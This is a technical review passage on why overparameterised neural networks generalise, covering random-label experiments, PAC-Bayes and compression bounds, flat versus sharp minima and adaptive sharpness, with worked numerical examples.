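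The random-label experiment also counts against the suggestion that a network's effective capacity is small because training reaches only a small fraction of the functions the network can represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If training could reach only a small set of functions, training error would be close to test error, and both would be high with random labels. But training error was zero.

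They also show that noisy labels limit how small any valid bound on the gap can be. Suppose each label in both the training and test data has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one of ten classes. About 18% of labels are then wrong, so no classifier can have an expected test error below 18%. A network that fits the training labels exactly must therefore have a gap of at least 18 points, however many examples it trains on.

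*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) uses the experiment to test proposed measures of generalisation. A good measure must take different values for networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones, though this is only a minimum requirement.

The argument leaves open whether the optimiser contributes to generalisation. A training procedure might return a simple function whenever one fits the data. No simple function fits random labels, so the same procedure would return a complicated one. Both the procedure and the simple pattern in the true labels would then help explain generalisation.

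Zhang and colleagues went further and wrote that the reasons optimisation is easy "must be different from the true cause of generalization". The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that whatever makes both true and random labels easy to fit is not sufficient for generalisation, though it may still be part of the cause. True labels were somewhat easier to fit, so whatever accounts for that difference might also help to explain test performance.

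Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, summarised the lesson by saying that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. That is fair for a network that fits any labels, but less fair for AlexNet with weight decay, where success at fitting the training labels is some evidence that they contain a pattern.

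### How labels affect the speed of training

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, explained why random labels take longer to fit, and used the quantities in that explanation to derive a bound on test error. They studied the same kind of network as the earlier convergence proof for one hidden layer, trained in the same way.

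Their analysis uses the matrix H from that proof, which records how much fitting one example changes the prediction on another. For inputs of length 1, its entries are

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of H and vᵢ its eigenvectors, which here are patterns of labels across the training set. If y is the list of labels and η the learning rate, the length of the error vector after k steps is approximately

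√( Σ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)² ).

The unfitted part of the labels along vᵢ therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ at each step. The network quickly fits labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

Two training examples show the effect. If the inputs are similar, with xᵢ·xⱼ = 0.9, the diagonal entries of H are 0.5 and the others are about 0.385. The eigenvalue is 0.885 for the pattern (1, 1), which gives both inputs the same label, and 0.115 for (1, −1), which gives them opposite labels. With small steps, opposite labels take nearly eight times as long to fit as matching labels. Random labels are slow to fit because they often assign different classes to similar images.

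To bound the test error, Arora and colleagues worked out how far the weights move during training. The total distance is about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ.

Directions with small eigenvalues are expensive here as well. In the example the sum is 2.3 for equal labels and 17.5 for opposite ones. Networks that stay within a given distance of their random starting weights form a restricted class, whose Rademacher complexity grows in proportion to the distance. This gives a bound on the test loss of

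√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

plus a smaller term that also shrinks as n grows. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must not change faster than the prediction does. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the formula also bounds the error rate.

Arora and colleagues proved that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for any number of examples if the labels are a linear function β·x with β of length 1. With 10,000 examples, the main term of the bound is then at most 0.042. For random labels of +1 and −1, more examples do not make the bound useful. The expected value of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λᵢ, which is at least 2n because the eigenvalues of H add up to n/2. The quantity under the square root in the main term therefore averages at least 4, so the bound usually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

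In experiments by Arora and colleagues on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, the true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As the share of random labels grew, the researchers' measure rose along with the test error.

Optimisation theory can therefore give some information about test error once it takes the labels into account. Training is fast and the bound is low both because similar inputs tend to have similar labels. The speed itself does not make the network generalise. Doubling a small learning rate η roughly halves the number of steps but leaves the bound unchanged, because η does not appear in it. Like the earlier convergence proofs, this one requires unrealistically wide networks, and it also requires very small starting weights.

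### Differences between learning and memorising

Networks can memorise random labels, but this does not show that they memorise real ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences between training on random labels and training on real ones.

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" trained 100 networks for a single epoch, each from a different random start, and recorded which of 1,000 examples each network got right. With real data, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and nearly all got certain others wrong, so some examples were much easier than others. With random noise as inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the networks still used some patterns in the images.

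Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example influenced the loss during training. On a small set of real digits, a few examples had most of the influence. On random data, the influence was spread across nearly all the examples, as one would expect if the network had to store each one separately.

When they randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, and then fell. To measure the complexity of what the network had learned, they counted how many images had a point very close by that the network classified differently. This number grew sharply as the network began to fit the random labels. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first. They also found that regularisers, especially dropout, could limit memorisation of random labels with little effect on validation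 accuracy for real data.

These results make it unlikely that networks merely memorise real data. They do not explain why the patterns that networks learn first carry over to new images, and Arpit and colleagues said that this remained unclear. They proposed defining a network's capacity relative to the data.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. When trained on the true labels, the networks mostly agreed on test images. When all 20 were trained on the same random labels, they agreed on the training images but made confident and conflicting predictions on the test images. The same random labels therefore led to different solutions, and each network's predictions on new images depended on its starting weights.

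Attri and Guth also found that the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy closely followed a + b/n for n training examples. For all kinds of data, b was about 75,000, while a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. The formula gives about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones on the full 50,000 images, and about 59 for random labels on a sixteenth of the images. Each example therefore needed fewer repetitions when there were more examples to memorise. Arpit and colleagues had instead found that larger sets of noise took more epochs. The two experiments used different networks and kinds of noise, and Attri and Guth could not identify the mechanism behind their result.

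*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the weight matrices of inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random labels. A low-rank matrix acts along only a few independent directions.

A network that has memorised wrong labels can have high test error even though its hidden layers still separate the true classes fairly well. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained networks on partly random labels, then used the same corrupted labels to build simple classifiers from the activity of the hidden layers. For most networks, the classifier from at least one layer had higher test accuracy than the network itself. This advantage appeared mainly late in training, when the network's test accuracy had fallen from its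 peak and that of the best layers had fallen less.

### Whether existing theory explains the result

Zhang and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by saying that nobody had yet found a precise formal sense in which such large networks are simple. Wilson (2025) replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that suitable theory has existed for decades and that generalisation never needed rethinking.

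Wilson's main idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that does not rule any out. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The penalty leads it to fit simple data with a simple curve, but it can still use the high-degree terms to fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that can favour smooth functions, also fitted CIFAR-10 exactly when some of the labels were random, and still generalised reasonably. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise and also generalise from real data.

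The formal part of the reply is a bound that depends on how briefly one can describe the trained network. Suppose a code fixed before training describes the network in C bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

ignoring a small correction for the length of the code. This is the formula that gave a bound of 19 when C was the 53 million bits needed to store every weight of the small Inception network. It becomes useful only if the network compresses well. With 50,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, a bound of 16.6% would require a description of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues have proved a bound of 16.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights.

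A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot pass this test. It must contain enough information to reproduce the labels from the images, which almost always takes about 166,000 bits. The bound is then about 1.07, so it gives no guarantee. Description length therefore meets the 2021 criterion, unlike Rademacher complexity.

Wilson's reply is compatible with the argument from random labels, because a solution's description length is a separate property from its training error. The disagreement is largely about what counts as an explanation. The bound shows that a network which fits the data and compresses well will probably generalise, but not why training finds such a network when the labels are real. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

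Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models through a theorem that holds for any distribution of data. They know of no comparable theorem for newer accounts, which appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. They accept that compression bounds can be informative for individual networks, but object that these bounds are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. However, once someone has trained and compressed a network, its compressed length is known, and the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple. The objection is stronger against using the bound to explain why deep learning succeeds in general.

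Simplicity also depends on how one describes a model. Zhang and colleagues found an example with kernel models, which are linear models on transformed inputs. They fitted MNIST exactly with the solution of smallest norm, which had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390, making the solution less simple by this measure, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

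Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simple models. One could suppose that the world is simple, or that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A more modest approach is to study one kind of data at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who attribute the success of deep networks on photographs to statistical regularities in natural images. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks suits image classification but is less suitable for tabular data.

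## Theory linking flat minima to test performance

The compression bounds above depend on how briefly a trained network can be described. A network at a flat minimum can be described more briefly because it still works when its weights change slightly, so they can be recorded less precisely. Theorists have used this idea to prove guarantees on test error, but these also depend on the size of the weights or on properties of the data. Other theorems show that some sharp solutions generalise well and some of the flattest ones do not.

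### Describing weights to limited precision

A flat minimum, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined it in *Flat Minima*, is a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument involves a sender who must transmit a trained network to a receiver who has the training inputs but not the labels. For each weight, the sender starts with the interval of allowed values and halves it repeatedly, using one bit each time to indicate which half contains the weight. The sender stops once the remaining interval lies within the weight's tolerance. If weight i can move by Δᵢ in either direction without changing the outputs on the training inputs much, the whole message takes about

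Σ log₂(1/Δᵢ)

bits, plus a constant. Doubling every tolerance saves one bit per weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then appealed to the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest description.

The description-length bound from the previous section shows roughly how much flatness this requires. With 50,000 training examples, the bound drops below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits. A network with 1.65 million weights exceeds that limit even at one bit per weight. To meet it, the description would have to use no bits for most weights, which means those weights could take any allowed value.

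In small experiments, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training method made most of the network unnecessary. In one task, the network had to learn from 200 noisy points to tell whether the first of a point's two coordinates was positive. The method left one of the 20 hidden neurons in use and removed the connection from the irrelevant coordinate. Over ten runs, its test error was at most 0.25 percentage points above the 9.27% minimum set by the noise, while ordinary training was 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. The largest remaining weight had a size of 30, so a network can have a short description without small weights.

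Inferring good test performance from a short description requires an assumption. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose a prior distribution over functions under which the most probable network lies at a flat minimum. As with the compression bounds, this supports the inference only if the prior suits the problem.

### A PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the test error of a network whose weights are randomly perturbed. The simplest version uses Gaussian noise and takes four steps.

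1. Before looking at the training data, choose a distribution P over the weights. Here, P draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Train the network to get weights w, then add normal noise with the same standard deviation σ to each weight. Call the resulting distribution Q.
3. Measure how far Q is from P with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. For a noisy weight vector v, that logarithm is (‖v‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²). With d weights, the average of ‖v‖² is ‖w‖² + dσ² and the average of ‖v − w‖² is dσ², so the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The number of weights cancels.
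4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

average test error ≤ average training error + √( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Both averages are over the noise. Noise raises the training error less at a flat minimum. For a smooth loss, the average rise is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). A flatter solution can therefore have a larger σ for the same rise in training error, which makes the square-root term smaller.

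With a squared weight norm of 100, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that tolerates noise with σ = 0.1 has a divergence of 5,000 and a square-root term of about 0.22. For a network that tolerates only σ = 0.02, the divergence is 125,000 and the term is about 1.12, so the bound gives no information. If these noise levels raise the loss by the same amount in both networks, the second network's Hessian trace is 25 times as large as the first's.

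The term also depends on the size of the weights. With σ = 0.1, increasing the squared norm from 100 to 400 raises the term from 0.22 to 0.45, although the network is just as tolerant of noise. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the general point that sharpness controls only one of the two terms in the bound, so a useful measure must combine it with something like the norm.

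One cannot simply choose the most favourable σ after training, because P depends on σ and the theorem requires P to be fixed in advance. The choice is allowed, however, if one lists the candidates before training and adjusts the failure probability. With 100 candidate values, applying the theorem to each with failure probability δ/100 makes all 100 bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so one can then use whichever σ gives the best bound. Dividing δ by 100 adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to a numerator of about 5,014 in the example with σ = 0.1, which has a negligible effect on the bound.

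### From 2017 to current bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, produced what they believed were the first explicit, informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They centred the prior P on the random starting weights instead of zero, so the bound depended on how far training had moved the weights. They also gave each weight its own noise level.

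The square root in the formula above is a convenient simplification. Dziugaite and Roy reported a tighter version, which limits the KL divergence between the training and test error rates, treating each rate as the probability that a biased coin lands heads. If the noisy network in the example with σ = 0.1 made no training errors, this version would bound its test error at 9.5% instead of 22%.

They trained fully connected networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then adjusted the weights and noise levels for another 200,000 gradient steps to lower the bound. For a network with 471,000 weights, the bound on test error was 16.1%. The noisy network's measured test error was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. A network with about 2.4 million weights had a bound of 22.3%. With random labels, the divergence rose from about 5,000 to about 201,000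 and the complexity term reached 1.35, so the bound correctly gave no guarantee.

These bounds were informative but loose, since counting errors on held-out images gave a bound of about 3%. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports much smaller gaps between the bound and the test error, with 1.5% against 1% on MNIST and 18% against 14.6% on CIFAR-10. The improvement relied partly on data-dependent priors. One can, for example, centre P on weights trained on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The final weights then lie close to the centre of P, which makes the divergence small even if the minimum is no flatter.

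Other researchers derived guarantees using compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained informative but loose ones by compressing trained networks. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports tighter ones and argues that compression alone can explain many facts about generalisation. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) objects that a tight bound may not identify the cause of generalisation. In its tests of this approach, the divergence hardly changed with the number of training examples, although learning becomes easier with more data. It adds that some bounds are tight only because they use a compressed network with a high training error. Such bounds may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises.

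Recent work has extended these methods to language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a compressed description of only the change that further training makes to a pre-trained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of models that grade answers, using an inequality equivalent to the kind Dziugaite and Roy used. Much of the progress since 2017 has therefore come from better priors and shorter descriptions, not from new evidence about flatness.

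### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that common measures of sharpness can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = a·relu(bx),

and train it on a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. For positive b, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At every such point the Hessian has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function but have very different curvature.

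| Quantity | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in loss within distance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Squared length of weights | 2 | 100.01 |

At (10, 0.1), raising b by 0.1 doubles the output, while at (1, 1) the same change raises it by a tenth. The two networks have the same loss on any test set, so the difference in sharpness cannot reflect a difference in generalisation.

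Dinh and colleagues proved that three popular definitions of flatness have this problem in ReLU networks. Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor preserves the function but can make the largest eigenvalue of a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily large. The same rescaling can also make the loss rise steeply within a fixed distance, by shrinking one layer until a step of that length can set the whole layer to zero. In the example, a step of 0.1 from (10, 0.1) can reach b = 0, where the output is zero.

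The third definition is the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays within some ε of its minimum. For a network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, so it cannot distinguish good minima from bad ones. In the example with ε = 0.005, the region contains all positive weights with ab between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given a, its width in b is 0.2/a. The area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

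Dinh and colleagues also considered arbitrary changes of coordinates. If a weight θ is written as 10η, the curvature with respect to η is 100 times that with respect to θ. A non-linear change can stretch the space around one minimum but not another, and so reverse which of the two is sharper.

The objection shows that sharp minima can generalise, so flatness in these senses is not necessary, though it leaves open whether flat minima can fail to generalise. Rescaling cannot make the example arbitrarily flat, because a² + b² is at least 2 when ab = 1.

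PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid, because for any weights one can centre the noise on a rescaled version of the same network. The weights (10, 0.1) give a poor bound, but noise centred on (1, 1) gives a better one for a noisy version of the same function. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds that simple rescalings which lower sharpness often raise the norm, so a measure that combines the two is more robust. For example, if batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves the function unchanged, but divides their curvature by four and multiplies their squared norm by four. The layer can tolerate noise with twice the standard deviation, so ‖w‖²/σ² stays the same. In the one-neuron example, however, sharpness and norm rise together, so combining them does not solve the problem.

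### Adaptive sharpness

A more direct reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's change to its size and which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define two versions. Worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest rise

L(w + δ) − L(w)

over all changes δ for which the vector of relative changes δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. Average-case adaptive sharpness is the mean rise when weight i receives normal noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|.

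For small changes around a minimum, both reduce to a reweighted Hessian, with each entry Hᵢⱼ multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. The worst case is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, and the average case is about ½σ² times its trace, Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². In the one-neuron example, the curvature is b² in the direction of a and a² in the direction of b. Weighting these by the squared weights gives

a²b² + b²a² = 2

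for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The other eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so the largest eigenvalue is also 2.

Andriushchenko and colleagues show that rescaling individual weights does not change adaptive sharpness if the network's function stays the same. But adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a classifier fits all its training labels, multiplying its outputs by a constant above 1 pushes the logistic loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any of its decisions. One remedy is to divide the outputs by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss.

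Some solutions that generalise well are also sharp even after correcting for rescaling. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained networks on artificial two-class problems and found that tighter decision boundaries could raise sharpness even when the networks generalised perfectly. These networks learned different functions, and a more demanding task could simply require a sharper solution.

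### Sharpness after removing symmetries

Adaptive sharpness accounts for rescaling, but some networks have other symmetries. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention layers compare parts of the input using dot products between lists of numbers called queries and keys. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged.

Such a rotation can change adaptive sharpness. For example, let u and v be vectors of two weights each, with loss ½(u·v − 1)². At u = v = (1, 0), the reweighted Hessian has trace 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives u = v ≈ (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the dot product and the loss unchanged but reduces the trace to 1. The trace of the ordinary Hessian is 2 in both cases, so ordinary curvature is more consistent than adaptive sharpness under this symmetry.

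A general solution is to treat all weights connected by a symmetry as a single point, which gives a space called a quotient. Distance in this space counts only movement that changes the function, so moving along a symmetry adds no distance. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some flat directions in ordinary weight space come from how weights represent a function rather than from the function itself. The zero eigenvalue in the one-neuron example corresponds to such a direction, because it runs along the curve ab = 1.

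*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) defines sharpness for transformers on such a quotient. Sharpness there is how much the loss rises within the set of points reachable by shortest paths of at most a given length.

The one-neuron example is simple enough to work out by hand. With positive weights, the quotient has one dimension, given by the product c = ab. If one measures small movements by relative changes in a and b, the distance from 1 to c is |ln c|/√2. Within distance ρ, c can reach e^(√2ρ), which gives a rise in loss of

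½(e^(√2ρ) − 1)².

For small ρ this is about ρ², which matches an adaptive sharpness of 2. With ρ = 0.1, the exact rises are 0.0115 on the quotient and 0.0107 by the adaptive definition, which follows a straight line instead of a curved path. With ρ = 1, they are 4.8 and 1.8. Da Silva and colleagues likewise found that a first-order approximation to their shortest paths gives existing adaptive measures, but for real transformers they needed higher-order terms to recover a strong correlation with generalisation.

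These corrections give equivalent weights the same sharpness for the symmetries they cover, but they do not establish that a flatter function generalises better.

### Flat solutions that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether all the flattest solutions to a simple task generalise. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers match and −1 if they differ (the XOR task), and the other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant. Wen and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and squared loss, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

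Even a small change in architecture can change the answer. The table also covers sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights as well as at the current ones.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, with a suitably complete training set | Yes |
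| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Wen and colleagues proved that slightly more than d examples, up to constant factors, are enough when the network has no bias terms. The flattest interpolating solutions then have an expected squared error of order d/n, ignoring logarithms. The proof shows that low sharpness limits the total size of the weights, which limits the network's Rademacher complexity. The neural tangent kernel needs at least order d² examples for the same task, so flatness is an advantage here.

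A bias term lets a neuron have a threshold, which makes memorisation possible. The inputs are corners of a cube, so for a training input xᵢ, the dot product xᵢ·x is d if x = xᵢ and at most d − 2 for any other corner. A neuron that computes relu(xᵢ·x − (d − 1)) therefore outputs 1 for xᵢ and 0 for every other input. With one such neuron per example, the network fits every training label and outputs 0 for all other inputs. For d = 30 and 100 examples, it gives the right answer for 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Without a bias, this construction is impossible, because a neuron that is active for one input is also active for about half of the others.

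Such a memorising network can be as flat as any network that fits the data. When every training error is zero, the trace of the Hessian is 2/n times the sum of the squared gradients of the outputs. For a network with biases, each squared gradient is at least 2√(d + 1), so the trace is at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. The memorising network reaches this minimum when its layers are suitably balanced. A network that classifies everything correctly, using four active neurons that respond to the four combinations of the first two inputs, also reaches it, so no rule based only on the trace can distinguish the two networks.

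Adaptive sharpness would distinguish these two networks. For d = 30, the memorising network has a reweighted trace of 1,744, because a small relative change in its large threshold greatly alters the output. A four-neuron network built from units such as relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a reweighted trace of 8. The counterexample therefore depends on which measure of sharpness is used, although this comparison does not show that every solution with minimal adaptive sharpness generalises.

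Wen and colleagues also trained networks with d = 30 and 100 examples. In networks with bias terms, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. Networks with a simplified form of layer normalisation, which divides each example's hidden activations by their combined length, also have memorising solutions of minimal sharpness. In these networks, however, SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Low sharpness cannot explain why SAM reached this solution rather than a memorising one, so some other feature of training must have favoured it.

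Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) proved in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that even in convex problems, some flat minima of the training loss have expected losses no better than trivial, while sharp minima generalise as well as possible. Misleading symmetries and poor local minima in neural networks therefore cannot be the only reasons that flatness fails to ensure good generalisation.

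### Learning a curve from noisy data

In some settings, flatness implies good generalisation. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of any width that predict a number from a single input, trained with squared loss on noisy labels.

One theoretical argument starts from the premise that gradient descent can settle only at sufficiently flat minima. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by about |1 − ηλ|, where η is the learning rate. The distance therefore grows if λ is above 2/η. With η = 0.1, for example, gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue is above 20.

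Low curvature then limits how much the learned function can bend. A ReLU network with one input computes a series of straight segments. Let V be the sum of the changes in slope where the segments meet, with changes near the middle of the data counting more than those near the edges. Qiao and colleagues proved that

V ≤ λ/2 − ½ + r√(2L),

where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, L is the training loss, and the inputs lie between −r and r, with r at least 1. At zero training loss, a learning rate of 0.1 keeps V at or below 9.5, and a rate of 0.2 keeps it at or below 4.5.

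Fitting noise exactly requires far more bending. Suppose the true function is zero and the n inputs are evenly spaced, with label noise of standard deviation s. Neighbouring inputs are of order 1/n apart and their labels differ by about s, so the segments between them have slopes of order sn. These slopes keep changing, and the total change in slope over n segments is of order sn². Every interpolating solution must therefore have curvature of at least that order, and gradient descent can settle at one only if the learning rate is at most of order 1/n².

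For bounded labels and predictions, Qiao and colleagues proved a bound on the generalisation gap of flat solutions that shrinks as n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors, so 32 times as many training examples make the bound about four times smaller. If the solution also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, and the true function is sufficiently regular, the solution's mean squared error against that function shrinks as n^(−4/5). This rate is nearly the best possible, whereas kernel methods cannot in general do better than n^(−2/3).

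The result connects the training landscape to test performance without explicit regularisation, but only in the interior of the data, such as the middle two thirds of the range when inputs are uniformly distributed. It also does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a solution that fits well. A higher learning rate forces the learned function to be smoother, and if the rate is too high, the function cannot follow the true curve.

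The edges matter much more with many inputs. In a 30-dimensional ball, about 96% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, compared with 10% in one dimension. Liang (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that flatness still implies generalisation with several inputs, but the guaranteed rates worsen exponentially with the number of inputs. Flat solutions can use neurons with large weights that respond to only a few points near the boundary, like the memorising neurons in the XOR task. Solutions with small weights, such as those that weight decay favours, do not have this problem.

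*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) gives an example of how weak such guarantees can be. It considers targets that depend on only a few directions in a d-dimensional input. Networks can learn these targets from roughly d examples, but with that many examples, bounds of this type scale as d^(−1/d), which is about 0.95 for d = 100.

### Logistic loss

The one-input result also depends on the loss function. Classifiers usually use logistic loss. Qiao and Wang (2025) proved in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that, with this loss, an arbitrarily flat solution can fit any set of labels, including noisy ones.

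Squared loss has the same curvature with respect to the prediction wherever the prediction is. Logistic loss becomes flatter as a classifier becomes more confident. If the network outputs γ for one class and −γ for the other, and gets every training label right, the curvature of the loss with respect to each output is about e^(−γ) for large γ. For n evenly spaced inputs, Qiao and Wang constructed a network of this kind whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

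(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

As γ grows, the exponential eventually outweighs everything else in the expression. With n = 100, the expression falls from about 4.5 at γ = 10 to 0.0004 at γ = 20. The loss landscape then hardly curves, even though the curve still bends sharply between neighbouring points with different labels, and bends more as γ grows.

Qiao and Wang showed that a network that has memorised noise can have weights in an extremely flat region of the loss landscape. This can happen because flatness, like adaptive sharpness, is sensitive to the size of the network's outputs. Their result is stronger than the rescaling objection from Dinh and colleagues, who showed that a network that generalises well can have weights in a sharp region.

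Limiting the size of the weights rules out these solutions. Qiao and Wang proved that the generalisation gap tends to zero if the network's outputs remain bounded and the length of its weight vector grows more slowly than n.

Flatness can then improve the guarantee in part of the input range. This result assumes that the true class probabilities are well away from 0 and 1 in some regions, and that the learned function's expected loss approaches the best possible value, however slowly. If the solution is also flat and fits the training data at least as well as the true function, its excess loss shrinks at a nearly optimal rate of n^(−2/5) in the interior of the span between the outermost of these regions. Within that span, the learned function must predict probabilities away from 0 and 1 at enough points for the curvature of the logistic loss to constrain its shape.

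Qiao and Wang's theorems describe the solutions that exist but do not predict which of them training will reach. In experiments with up to 400 examples and 400 hidden neurons, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not settle at the flat, memorising solutions, especially with more examples. Larger learning rates led to simpler, smoother functions, as they had with squared loss.

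## Studies comparing sharpness with test error across many networks

The theorems in the previous section do not settle whether the networks people train in practice generalise better at flatter minima. To test this, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute a measure such as sharpness for each from its training data, and check whether the measure predicts which networks do better on test data. In the largest early comparison, sharpness was among the best predictors. Later comparisons with larger networks mostly found that common measures of sharpness had little correlation with test error, or that sharper networks did better.

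### Rank correlation and confounding

Most of these studies use Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ. To compute it, one takes every pair of networks and checks whether the sharper one also has the higher test error. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs).

The coefficient τ is 1 if sharpness ranks the networks in the same order as test error, −1 if the order is reversed, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The share of pairs that sharpness ranks correctly is (1 + τ)/2, so when τ is 0.5, sharpness ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Here is an invented example with four networks.

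| Network | Sharpness | Test error | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14% | No |
| B | 2 | 15% | No |
| C | 3 | 9% | Yes |
| D | 4 | 10% | Yes |

The sharper network has the higher test error in pairs A–B and C–D and the lower test error in the other four pairs, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Among networks with the same augmentation, τ is 1, meaning that the sharper network always generalises worse. The pooled τ has the opposite sign because augmentation in this example both raises sharpness and lowers test error, and four of the six pairs compare a network trained with augmentation to one trained without it.

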